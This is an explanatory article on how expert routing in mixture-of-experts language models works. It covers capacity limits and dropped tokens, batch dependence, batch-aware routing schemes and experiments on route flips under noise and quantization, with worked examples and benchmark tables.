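# How expert routing changes the behavior of mixture-of-experts language models

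## How a mixture-of-experts model works and what it means to err differently

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model sends each piece of text through only a few of its many parallel sub-networks, called experts, whereas a dense model uses all its weights for every piece. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces the idea to 1991, when Jacobs and colleagues proposed a group of small networks and a gate that mixes their outputs. In that version, every expert ran on every input. Shazeer and colleagues later ran only the few highest-scoring experts, so that a model could grow without a matching rise in the computation for each word. Most frontier open models now use this design, according to *MoE Pretraining* (Xin, 2026).

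Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, also called sparse models, choose experts, a step that dense models lack. Whether this step makes them err differently from dense models depends partly on how it works and partly on what "differently" means.

### The feed-forward block and the layer that replaces it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 61 layers and uses vectors of 7,168 numbers, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

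Each layer of a transformer, the standard architecture, has two parts. Attention mixes information between tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can take in information from the word "river" earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward block then processes each token's vector on its own. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. In a dense model, every token goes through the same matrices. The layer then adds the block's output to the vector that went in. Because of this addition, called the residual connection, a block that outputs zero leaves the token's vector unchanged.

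An MoE layer keeps the attention part and replaces the single feed-forward block with n experts, each a feed-forward block of its own, and a router, a small learned function that scores the experts for each token. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, write the layer's output as

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{TopK}(s(h))} g_i(h)\, E_i(h)$$

h is the token's vector when it reaches the experts, and E_i(h) is the output of expert i. The router computes s(h), a list of n scores, one per expert. TopK(s(h)) is the set of the k experts with the highest scores, and only these run. The weight g_i(h) is the softmax of the chosen scores, which divides the exponential of expert i's score by the sum of the exponentials for all k chosen experts. The weights are therefore positive and add up to one. The residual connection then adds h to y.

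Take a layer with eight experts and k = 2, and suppose that the router gives experts 1 to 8 the scores 1.2, 0.3, 2.0, −0.5, 0.9, 1.6, −1.1 and 0.4. Experts 3 and 6 win. The exponentials of 2.0 and 1.6 are about 7.39 and 4.95, so expert 3 gets the weight 7.39 / 12.34, or 0.60, and expert 6 gets 0.40. To keep the arithmetic short, let the vectors have two numbers instead of thousands. If expert 3 outputs (1.0, −2.0) and expert 6 outputs (3.0, 0.5), then

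$$y = 0.60 \times (1.0, -2.0) + 0.40 \times (3.0, 0.5) = (1.8, -1.0)$$

With h = (0.5, 2.0), the residual connection passes on (2.3, 1.0). The other six experts do no work for this token.

If expert 1's score rises from 1.2 to 1.599, the output stays exactly the same because expert 1 is still in third place. At 1.601, it displaces expert 6 and takes over a weight of about 0.40. If expert 1's output is (−1.0, 2.0), this 0.002 change in score moves y from (1.8, −1.0) to (0.2, −0.4). In a dense feed-forward block, by contrast, a tiny change in the input makes only a tiny change in the output. The routing margin is the gap between the scores of the last expert chosen and the best one not chosen. A near-tie is a decision where this margin is so small that rounding can change the choice. A route flip is a change in the set of chosen experts for the same token in the same context.

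The formula also limits the effect of one flip. The last expert chosen has the lowest weight, which cannot exceed 1/k, or 1/2 when two experts are chosen and 1/16 when sixteen are. Near-ties do not occur in the first three MoE layers of DeepSeek-V4, because a fixed function of the token's identity picks the experts there and rounding has no scores to change.

### Small experts, shared experts and the count of parameters

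Early MoE language models had a few large experts. Many recent ones have fine-grained experts, which are narrower and more numerous. Jha and colleagues define granularity as the width of an expert divided by the width of the dense block it replaces. If experts are a quarter as wide, a model can run four of them with the same computation as one dense block. Narrower experts also allow more combinations. A model that runs two of eight experts has 28 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four and running eight of the resulting 32 takes the same computation but allows about 10.5 million sets.

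Some models also have shared experts, which run for every token regardless of the router's scores. Designers include them to hold commonly needed knowledge, so that the routed experts don't each have to learn it. Li notes that Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model from Alibaba, has fine-grained experts but no shared ones.

Because most experts are idle for any given token, an MoE model has two sizes. Total parameters are all the weights it stores, and active parameters are those it uses for one token. Li approximates the active parameters as k/N of the weights in the routed experts, where N is the number of routed experts in a layer, plus the weights used for every token, including those in attention and any shared experts.

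In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, routed experts hold about 1.55 trillion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters. The model has 61 layers with 384 routed experts each, and each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 3,072 numbers, or about 66 million weights. A token uses 6 routed experts per layer, which comes to about 24 billion weights over all layers. The one shared expert per layer adds 4 billion in total. The declared active size is 49 billion, so the remaining 21 billion or so must be mostly attention.

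### Load balancing

Without intervention, a router can end up sending most tokens to a few experts. Only the experts that receive a token are trained on it, so heavily used experts may keep improving while others go untrained for long stretches. Uneven use also wastes hardware, because the other chips must wait for the one with the busiest expert. Developers therefore push the router to spread tokens more evenly, a practice called load balancing.

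One common way to balance expert use is to add a penalty during training, α N Σ f_i P_i, where N is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, P_i is the average probability the router gave that expert, and α sets the penalty's strength. With eight experts and one chosen per token, the penalty is α when use is perfectly even and 8α when every token goes to a single expert. The drawback is that the penalty also changes the weights being trained to predict text. A newer method, which DeepSeek-V4 uses along with a very weak penalty, adds a bias to each expert's score, raising the bias slightly when the expert is underused and lowering it when the expert is overused. The bias affects only which experts are chosen. In the example above, a bias of 0.5 would raise expert 1's score from 1.2 to 1.7, above expert 6's, but the weight on its output would still be based on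 the original 1.2.

So whether an expert is in the top k depends on the token's content and on a correction for how many tokens the expert received during training. This is one reason to be careful with labels such as "the mathematics expert".

### What happens on a server

A company that runs a model for many users processes their tokens together in batches, because fetching weights from memory takes nearly as long for one token as for many. A dense model sends the whole batch through the same matrices, while an MoE layer divides it among experts. If a batch has 256 tokens and each uses 8 of 128 experts, each expert gets an average of 16 tokens, but the actual number for each expert depends on what all the users in the batch sent. Some systems cap the number of tokens an expert can process per batch, a limit called expert capacity.

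Large models do not fit on one chip, so operators spread the experts over several. *LatentMoE* (2026) gives the example of Qwen3-235B-A22B on 64 chips, where each chip holds two of each layer's 128 experts. With eight experts active, the system may have to send a token's vector to as many as eight chips in every layer, and must then collect the results and add them up.

The order of that addition matters because computers keep only a fixed number of digits. On a machine that keeps three, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding 0.4 to 0.4 first and then adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the effect is the same, and a model does billions of such additions for each token. Software cuts long sums into pieces that run in parallel, and how it cuts them can depend on the size of the batch. DeepSeek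 therefore wrote its own routines for V4 so that a request gets bit-identical results whatever else is in the batch, a property called batch invariance.

For most users, random sampling hides these differences because it is a far larger source of randomness. At each step, a model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how likely the draw is to pick less probable tokens. Greedy decoding, or temperature zero, always takes the most probable token. It would give the same answer every time if arithmetic were exact, but rounding can change which of two nearly equally probable tokens ranks first. Once one token differs, the model generates the rest of the answer from different text.

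Dense models have this problem too, but in an MoE model near-ties can also occur in routing, which happens often. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 58 layers with a learned router, so it makes 58,000 routing decisions in an answer of 1,000 tokens.

### Which models are sparse

Developers who publish a model's weights usually also state its design. The largest model in the table below is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the October 2026 successor as the same network with further training. When DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash in September, it gave two active parameter counts, one for input text and a larger one for output text. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model that is part of a government program for domestic AI. Li's survey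 covers the others, including LongCat-2.0, whose number of active parameters varies from token to token, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Routed experts used | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 16 of 896, plus 2 shared | Moonshot AI |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 6 of 384, plus 1 shared | *DeepSeek-V4* |
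| LongCat-2.0 | 1.6 trillion | 33–56 billion | varies | Li |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 8 of 256, plus 1 shared | *A.X K2 Technical Report* |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 8 billion (input), 16 billion (output) | – | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 6 of 256, plus 1 shared | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 8 of 128 | Li |
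| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion | 4 of 128 | Li |

Some developers of closed models do not disclose whether their models are sparse or how large they are. Outsiders cannot inspect a router without the weights, so direct evidence about routing comes mostly from open models.

### Three ways to err differently

A dense model and a sparse one that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly could still differ in three ways, and we can't draw conclusions about two of them from a finding about the third.

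Two models that make the same number of errors can differ in how much their answers vary between identical requests. One might miss the same 20 questions every time, while the other misses a somewhat different 20 on each run. The jump in the worked example is the reason to suspect that sparse models vary more. A tester can check by repeating a prompt under greedy decoding and counting the differences, then doing the same with a dense model on the same serving software, since rounding affects both. The tester also has to know which model is answering. DeepSeek announced that from September 14, 2026 it would send requests for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash, so anyone who repeated a prompt under the old name before and after that date would have compared two different models.

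On average, sparse and dense models may make mistakes on different kinds of task. A sparse model stores far more parameters than it uses at once, which might help it recall facts more than it helps it reason. The two V4 models show what such a difference looks like. Before post-training, Pro scored 55.2 and Flash scored 30.1 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, but they scored 87.5 and 86.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. However, both models are sparse, and Pro has more total and active parameters, so comparing them cannot show which size matters or what routing contributes. Comparisons between developers are even weaker evidence. Li warns that training data, the amount of training and later tuning often differ, so benchmark scores across models cannot isolate the effect of an architecture. Even in a controlled experiment, researchers must decide what to hold equal.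 A sparse model with as many active parameters as a dense one has many more in total, while one with the same total does much less computation per token.

An expert is a natural unit to remove when testing whether a behavior can fail because a few components fail. A researcher bars the router from choosing the expert, and the next-best expert takes its place. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that would disable 66 million of 1.6 trillion weights. If the model then refuses harmful requests measurably less often, the expert is called safety-critical. Removing so little may not have much effect, because several experts run for each token and others may have learned much the same thing. Li suggests that a group of experts across layers may be a more meaningful unit than any single one. A dense model might also keep a behavior in a small share of its weights. It has no experts to switch off, so a fair comparison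 has to remove something equivalent, such as the same number of neurons.

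## Capacity limits, dropped tokens and dependence on other requests

Under plain top-k routing, the choice of experts for a token depends only on that token's vector, which depends only on the text of the same request. The load-balancing bias does not change this, because developers fix it after training. DeepSeek-V3, the predecessor of V4, also limits each token to experts on at most four machines, but it picks those machines by the token's own scores, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Apart from rounding effects, one user's request cannot alter another's answer in such a model unless a layer limits how many tokens each expert may process.

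### When an expert is full

Designers usually set expert capacity in proportion to the load each expert would have if use were perfectly even:

$$C = \left\lfloor \frac{\gamma N k}{E} \right\rfloor$$

Here N is the number of tokens in the batch, k the number of experts per token, E the number of experts, and γ the capacity factor. The brackets mean rounding down. A capacity factor of 1.25 gives each expert a quarter more room than it would need if tokens were spread evenly. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a survey, notes that experts waste computation on empty padding when the factor is large, while they discard tokens when it is small.

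Take a batch of 8 tokens, 4 experts, k = 1 and γ = 1. Each expert then holds 1 × 8 × 1 / 4 = 2 tokens. Half the tokens belong to user A and half to user B:

| Place in the batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B |
| Highest-scoring expert | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the layer fills places in batch order, tokens 1 and 3 take both places in expert 1, and the layer drops token 6. The layer's output y for that token is zero, so only the residual connection carries the token forward. Suppose token 6 has the vector h = (0.5, 2.0) and expert 1 would have output (−1.0, 2.0). The next layer then receives (0.5, 2.0), unchanged, instead of (−0.5, 4.0). Expert 4 has a free place, but this rule leaves it empty.

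If the server instead puts B's request first, with both prompts unchanged, expert 1 takes tokens 6 and 1. The layer then drops token 3, which belongs to A. The effect also spreads within a request, because attention in later layers passes information from the altered vector to the tokens after it.

Sharing a batch can prevent dropped tokens as well as cause them. If A's request runs alone, N falls to 4 and the capacity to 1, so the layer always drops token 3. If A's request shares a batch with B's and comes first, the layer keeps that token. B's request loses no tokens when it runs alone.

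When a token uses several experts and one is full, the token usually loses only part of its processing. In the earlier example with experts 3 and 6, if expert 6 were full and the layer did not rescale the remaining weight, the combined output would be 0.60 × (1.0, −2.0) = (0.6, −1.2) instead of (1.8, −1.0). Shared experts have no capacity limit and still process every token.

*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) shows that when an expert reaches its capacity limit, other requests in the batch can change a model's output for a given request.

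Experts can still exceed their capacity limit when a model is trained for balance. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) gives an example with six tokens and two experts. Two tokens go to expert 1, which has a router probability of 1 for them. The other four go to expert 2, which has a probability of 0.6 to expert 1's 0.4. Without its strength α, the balancing penalty described earlier is 14/15. That is lower than the penalty of 1 for two experts with equal loads and equal average probabilities, even though expert 2 has twice as many tokens as expert 1. With γ = 1, each expert could hold three tokens, so the layer would drop one of expert 2's four.

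### Filling places by order, by score or by expert

The example above uses token-choice routing, in which each token goes to its own highest-scoring experts. When too many tokens choose the same expert, the layer decides which to keep by batch order. A layer can use the scores instead. Suppose the scores for expert 1 are 0.5 for token 1, 0.9 for token 3 and 0.7 for token 6. Expert 1 then keeps tokens 3 and 6, and the layer drops token 1 however the server orders the requests. A's answer still depends on B's request, because expert 1 would have kept token 1 if token 6 had gone to another expert.

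In expert-choice routing, each expert selects the C tokens with the highest scores for it, instead of each token selecting its experts. This fills every expert exactly to capacity, but several experts may select the same token while other tokens are not selected at all. Whether a token gets processed depends on how its scores compare with those of every other token in the group, so when a group mixes tokens from different requests, the processing of each request depends on the others.

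Expert choice also fits poorly with models that write one token at a time. In training, an expert that picks from a whole text compares each token with later ones, which do not yet exist when the model generates. Production systems widely use token choice, according to *MoEBlaze* (2026). Some diffusion language models, which refine many positions of a text together, still use expert choice. In the main fixed-capacity setup in *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), an average of 2.7% of tokens per layer had no routed expert, compared with 8.0% in a variant that changed the capacity from step to step. Shared experts processed those tokens in both cases.

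Dropping was far more common in older measurements. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues, 2023) counted the tokens that no expert processed in image-recognition models, mostly with one expert per token and no spare capacity. With 16 to 32 experts, models commonly dropped about 15% of tokens. With 100 to 1,000 experts, token choice dropped up to about 25%, and expert choice dropped more than 40–50% in some layers because most experts picked the same tokens. Expert choice still produced more accurate models. When it drops a token, another token fills the expert's place, whereas token choice leaves computing power unused. Raising the capacity factor to 1.125 reduced dropping. Filling places by score also reduced it and improved accuracy considerably.

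Those rates come from small image models with deliberately tight limits, so they are a poor guide to current language models. The paper's more lasting point is that when tokens from different inputs compete for places, the model is deterministic only for the batch as a whole. This remark contributed to a 2023 conjecture about why GPT-4's answers varied. The design Puigcerver and colleagues proposed avoids the competition by giving each expert weighted averages of all the tokens in one image. They acknowledge that such averages are hard to use in a model that must not look ahead in a text.

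### What current systems do

Several developers now omit capacity limits. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the model drops no tokens in training or in use, and attributes this to load balancing and the way DeepSeek deploys the model. He, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capacity-Aware Inference* that this deployment includes keeping copies of busy experts on several chips. They add that DeepSeek-V2 did drop tokens in training.

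The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes training without a capacity limit, called dropless routing. Short trial runs showed no meaningful difference in quality between capacity factors of 1.0 and 1.5, so the case for dropless routing rested more on keeping every token's information than on measured quality. Early training steps took about 15% longer than with a factor of 1.5, but the gap shrank as the router learned to spread tokens evenly.

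Software defaults also favor dropless routing. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a widely used training library in which dropless routing is the default. Hayes and colleagues report that the default code of Mixtral-8×7B, a popular open model, sets no capacity limit, and He and colleagues say that existing models often run dropless. In *ELDR*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2026) worked with vLLM, a common serving engine, and kept every expert assignment that the router made. This evidence covers open models and software, so it doesn't establish what the operators of closed models do.

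Capacity limits are now used mainly in training. Megatron Core offers them as an option because fixed sizes let the hardware run a prepared sequence of operations without replanning each step. *CIPHER-MoE* (2026) reports that, in experiments on models with more than 250 billion parameters, dropping the tokens that exceeded an expert's limit worked better than sending them to other experts with room, and suggests this is because rerouted tokens change what the receiving experts learn.

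A capacity limit that applies only in training cannot make a finished model's answers depend on other users' requests, but it may still affect the weights. In the small-scale experiments of *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), stricter limits led to less specialized experts, and the harm from dropped tokens outweighed the benefit of specialization.

### Dropping tokens to save time

Some researchers want to bring back token dropping for models in use, to shorten the wait for the busiest expert. He et al. found that the busiest expert in OLMoE, a small open model, could receive more than seven times the average load. Their method, Token Drop, applies a capacity limit to an already trained model, without retraining. It applies the limit separately to the tokens on each chip, so a request competes only with others on the same chip.

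The table gives OLMoE's average score over eight benchmarks for four ways of choosing which tokens to drop. With no capacity limit, the score is 64.0.

| Tokens dropped first | γ = 2.0 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest in the batch | 60.8 | 55.1 | 51.8 |
| Earliest in the batch | 60.8 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| Random | 61.3 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Lowest score | 64.0 | 63.1 | 61.1 |

Dropping by position therefore hurts accuracy as well as repeatability. At γ = 1.0, it lowers accuracy by about 12 points, compared with 3 for dropping by score. The router's scores evidently contain information about which assignments matter.

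A second method, Expanded Drop, also lets tokens use spare places in other experts on the same chip. On Mixtral-8×7B-Instruct with γ = 1.5, Token Drop made the whole model 1.87 times as fast and lowered the average score over nine benchmarks from 74.3 to 73.8. Expanded Drop made it 1.85 times as fast, with an average score of 74.5. The gains were smaller for models with many experts on each chip, since a chip's total load varies less than that of any one expert. On a Qwen3 model, limiting each chip's total load gave a speedup of 1.31 and lowered the score from 75.6 to 74.8.

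The losses varied by benchmark. Under Token Drop, DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat lost 1.1 points on average, but 3.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and none on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In a model that also takes images as input, the choice of which tokens to drop mattered even more. With γ = 1.0, dropping image tokens first lowered a perception score from 1,358 to 1,347, while dropping text tokens first lowered it to 1,114.

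Rarely used experts also matter. Skipping the least busy tenth of OLMoE-Instruct's experts removed only 2% of the token assignments but lowered the average score by 3.0 points, while Token Drop removed 12% and lowered it by 1.2. The rarely used experts may be essential to the few tokens routed to them. All these tests measured accuracy, so they don't show how often the same request would get a different answer if it were processed alongside different requests.

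### Choosing experts for the whole batch

Text generation creates a different bottleneck. At each step the server processes only one new token per request, so it spends most of its time fetching expert weights from memory, and each additional expert adds to the wait. Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, calculate that 16 tokens choosing 8 of 128 experts at random would need about 82 different experts:

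$$128 \times \left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{8}{128}\right)^{16}\right) \approx 82$$

A capacity limit would be a crude tool here. With γ = 1, each expert would accept only one token, so the layer would drop about 46 of the 128 assignments but still have to fetch all 82 experts.

Batch-aware routing restricts every token to a set of experts chosen for the whole batch, so a request's output depends on other requests by design. Opportunistic Expert Activation does this in two steps. Each token first keeps its few highest-scoring experts, say three, regardless of the rest of the batch. The server loads all of these experts, and each token then fills its remaining five places with the highest-scoring experts already loaded. Because fetching the weights takes most of the time, the additional computation adds very little time.

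The batch does not affect the selection of the first three experts, but it can affect their weights in the sum, because the layer rescales the weights over all the experts a token uses. A change in the last five therefore also changes the weights of the first three.

Oncescu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B with at most 16 requests at a time. Keeping three experts per token cut the delay in the MoE layers by 39%. The table shows accuracy in percent on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), graduate-level science (GPQA) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

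| Benchmark | Unmodified, 8 experts | Best 3 experts only | Best 3 plus experts loaded for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 80.4 | 51.2 | 80.0 |
| GPQA | 60.2 | 45.7 | 58.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 62.1 | 37.4 | 61.2 |
| MATH-500 | 92.8 | 91.1 | 93.5 |

The middle column applies to a request that runs alone on such a server, as can happen at a quiet hour. The request cannot borrow experts from others, so each of its tokens gets only its own three. If the operator kept the same setting, the model's expected AIME score would fall from about 80 to about 51 when no other requests were running. Oncescu and colleagues suggest that operators could keep more experts per token when batches are small.

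The larger Qwen3-235B-A22B needed five guaranteed experts, and the delay in its MoE layers fell by 15%. The abstract reports no statistically significant loss of accuracy, but the score on LiveCodeBench fell from 68.5 to 66.1, which the main text of the paper describes as a slight decline.

Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri (2026), in *BASE*, go further and fix the number of experts that the server may load for the entire batch. They rank experts by how much the layer's output would change without them:

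$$D_i = \sum_{t} g_i(h_t)^2 \, \lVert E_i(h_t) \rVert^2$$

For each token t that chose expert i, the sum adds the square of the expert's weight times the squared length of its output. That output isn't available until the expert runs, so a small linear function trained for each expert predicts the output's size from the token's vector. The server loads the experts with the highest totals, and each token uses the best of those.

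This rule does not guarantee any token an expert. A token that is vital to one request can lose its place to a token that matters moderately to many requests.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B with 16 requests at a time, a budget of 16 experts per layer made generation 60% faster and barely changed the average score over eight benchmarks, from 82.50 to 82.47. A budget of 10 experts made generation 73% faster but lowered the average to 76.38. Nearly all of that loss came from a few kinds of task. The score on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, fell from 78.8 to 59.8, while the score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, went from 88.4 to 89.0.

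The score also depends on what replaces a missing expert. In a separate test with a budget of 10, Abbasi and colleagues found an average score of 76.5 when each token used its next-best loaded expert, and 74.2 when the layer left the missing expert's place empty. Substituting the loaded expert that earlier measurements had shown to be most similar to the missing one gave only 27.5. Different experts' outputs for the same token point in almost unrelated directions, so using one expert's output at another's weight adds error.

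Oncescu and colleagues expect their method to work better when a batch contains varied requests, because more experts are then available to borrow. A fixed budget should work less well on such batches, because their tokens choose more experts and the server must leave out more of those experts. Both methods process the prompt with the normal router and restrict experts only while the model generates its answer.

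Servers can save some of the same time without overriding the router by grouping requests that are likely to use the same experts. Choi and colleagues found that batches from a single field, such as law or medicine, used 17–21% fewer experts than mixed batches of the same size. Their system records which experts process a prompt and sends the request to a machine already handling similar ones. Across three models, this reduced the median time per generated token by an average of 5.4–14.5%, depending on the model and the requests, compared with assigning requests to machines in turn. They call the method lossless because every token still runs the experts that its router selected. Regrouping requests can still change the order of additions, so bit-identical answers would also require batch invariance.

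## Experiments that perturb the router's inputs

A server that never overrides the router can still send the same token to different experts on two occasions, because rounding errors in the router's scores can vary with batch size. To find out how much such errors matter, researchers add noise to a token's vector, swap one expert for another, or store a model's numbers with fewer digits, and then count the experts and output tokens that change.

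### The margin condition

A router typically computes expert i's score as the dot product of the token's vector h and a learned vector r_i. If rounding changes h by a small amount Δh, the score changes by r_i · Δh. This change is usually small, but it can reverse the order of two nearly equal scores.

Let s_(k) be the lowest score among the k chosen experts, s_(k+1) the highest score among the rest, and m the routing margin s_(k) − s_(k+1). If every score moves by less than m/2, the chosen set stays the same. To see why, take any chosen expert. Its score was at least s_(k), so it is still above s_(k) − m/2. Any other expert's score was at most s_(k+1), so it is still below s_(k+1) + m/2. These two limits are the same number, halfway between the two scores:

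$$s'_{\text{chosen}} > s_{(k)} - \frac{m}{2} = s_{(k+1)} + \frac{m}{2} > s'_{\text{other}}$$

Every chosen expert therefore still outranks every other one. Yu, Wang and Chen (2026) state this condition in *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* and add that it applies before any capacity limit. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since raising every score by 5, for example, changes nothing. Even when the same experts are chosen, the output can change, because their weights still shift slightly with the scores.

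Suppose that expert a, with a score of 2.001, is the last one chosen, and expert b, with 2.000, is the highest-scoring expert not chosen. The margin is 0.001, so the condition guarantees the same choice only if each score moves by less than 0.0005. Many models compute in bf16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 1/64 (about 0.0156) between 2 and 4. Both scores round to 2, so they tie, and which expert runs depends on how the sorting routine orders equal numbers. Rounding can also widen a gap. For example, 2.007 rounds down to 2, while 2.009 rounds up to 2.0156. Since rounding in this range moves each score by at most 1/128, it can't change the choice if the margin is above 1/64.

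At a tie, experts a and b would get the same weight w, and the other chosen experts would keep theirs. Swapping a for b therefore changes the layer's output by about

$$w\,\bigl(E_a(h) - E_b(h)\bigr)$$

In the earlier example, where expert 1 displaced expert 6, this difference was (1.6, −0.6). The difference can be large even when the two experts' scores are equal, because the scores are computed with the router's weights and the outputs with each expert's own weights.

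Close decisions are common. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured margins in OLMoE, which runs 8 of 64 experts, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128. The median margin was between 0.047 and 0.078, depending on the model and the text, and 62–79% of decisions had a margin below 0.1. For scores between 2 and 4, the median is only three to five bf16 steps. Adding experts tends to make near-ties more frequent because more scores fall in the same range.

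### Adding noise

Li and Wicker (2026), in *Variational Routing*, tested how much noise it takes to change the choice of experts in Granite-MoE-3B, an IBM model with 32 MoE layers that each run 8 of 40 experts. After fine-tuning the model on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they added Gaussian noise to the token vectors just before the attention part of one layer at a time, so that disturbances from earlier layers could not build up. They compared the experts chosen with and without noise using Jaccard similarity, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. If noise replaces one of the eight experts, the similarity is 7/9, or 0.78.

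Similarity dropped sharply once the noise level reached 0.005. At 0.01, the least stable layers were the first two, the last four and two groups in between. The experiment first appeared in a master's thesis, Li (2025), *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, where Li cautions that this pattern of layers is specific to the Granite model. In Qwen1.5-MoE, which runs 4 of 60 experts per token, Li and Wicker found an average similarity of 0.938 at a noise level of 0.001, 0.614 at 0.005 and 0.532 at 0.01. Replacing one of a token's four experts gives a similarity of 0.6, so at 0.005 a typical token had about one expert replaced.

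The noise in the Granite experiment is larger than Li and Wicker suggest when they call such noise minute. The noise level is a fraction of the length of the whole vector, and each of the vector's 1,536 numbers receives independent noise of that size, so the total disturbance is about √1536, or 39, times the noise level. At a level of 0.01, the disturbance is 39% as long as the vector, and at 0.001, the lowest level tested, it is 4%. Rounding a vector once to bf16 moves it by at most 0.4% of its length. The experiment therefore shows that moderate noise changes routes, but it provides little evidence about rounding.

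Li and Wicker also tested more directly whether changing the route does harm. In one layer at a time, they replaced the top-k rule with a random draw that favored high-scoring experts. Accuracy fell considerably when they changed either of the first two layers. In most middle and later layers, accuracy stayed about the same and the model's confidence matched it better. Choosing experts somewhat randomly in one later layer appears to do little damage to multiple-choice answers, although those answers are only one letter long.

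### Swapping in a runner-up

Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *HDA-MoE*, replaced experts directly. For each token and layer in four models, they replaced one chosen expert with a runner-up, using the runner-up's own weight. They then compared the experts' combined output before and after by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity averaged 0.949 when they replaced an expert ranked below the first. Replacing the highest-scoring expert changed the output more.

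A similarity of 0.949 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. If the output keeps its length, the old and new outputs differ by about 0.32 times that length, so the change is small but not negligible. This is consistent with the finding by Abbasi and colleagues that different experts' outputs point in almost unrelated directions, if the replaced expert contributes little to the sum. For example, if the experts' outputs are unrelated, replacing one that supplies 5% of the sum's squared length with another of the same size leaves a similarity of 0.95. Rounding near the boundary affects the last expert chosen, which has the lowest weight, so these swaps should usually be among the milder ones.

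Huang and colleagues use these substitutions to relieve overloaded parts of a chip. Their method lowers the scores of experts that would cause delays, which reroutes many tokens in many layers. The table gives results for three of the models, with ranges over three hardware settings. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so an increase means lower quality.

| Model | Next-token predictions unchanged | Increase in perplexity | GSM8K score, original | GSM8K score, altered routes |
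|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8×7B | 88% | 8–9% | 63.2 | 64.1–64.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 82–84% | 6–8% | 70.1 | 70.1–70.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 73–87% | 11–56% | 74.8 | 74.5–74.7 |

Between 12% and 27% of predicted tokens changed, but scores on school mathematics changed by a point or less, so many of the new tokens must have been acceptable alternatives. Huang and colleagues conclude that the method largely preserves the original model's function, but a 56% increase in perplexity in one setting is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. In that setting, the method replaced the highest-scoring expert for about a quarter of tokens, so it was no longer exchanging only marginal experts.

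A model can also learn to use different routes. In *ReMoE*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2026) retrained only the routers of two models so that neighboring tokens would share more experts. Expert reuse rose by 26–27%, and task performance held up. Training selected these routes, so they are likely to be better than routes selected by rounding errors.

### Changed routes under quantization

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. It can change routes even if the router keeps its full precision, because the router's input comes from quantized parts of the model. The damage then comes both directly from the less exact numbers and from sending tokens to different experts.

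Gu (2026), in *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, separated the two in OLMoE. Gu simulated 4-bit storage of the model's key-value cache, which holds what attention needs to know about earlier tokens. One run used the original model and another the quantized model with its own routes. A third run used the quantized model but forced it to use the original model's experts and weights. If L is the average loss, or the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token, then the share of the damage due to changed routes is

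$$\frac{L(\text{quantized, own routes}) - L(\text{quantized, original routes})}{L(\text{quantized, own routes}) - L(\text{original model})}$$

Restoring the original routes removed a 0.31 share of the loss increase caused by quantization, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.41. In Gu's preregistered repeat, the share was 0.23, as quantization raised the loss by 0.0757 and restoring the routes removed 0.0175 of that. A fourth run put the quantized model's routes into the original model, which raised the loss by 0.0092. The changed routes therefore added about twice as much loss when the rest of the computation was also quantized, so no single number describes their effect.

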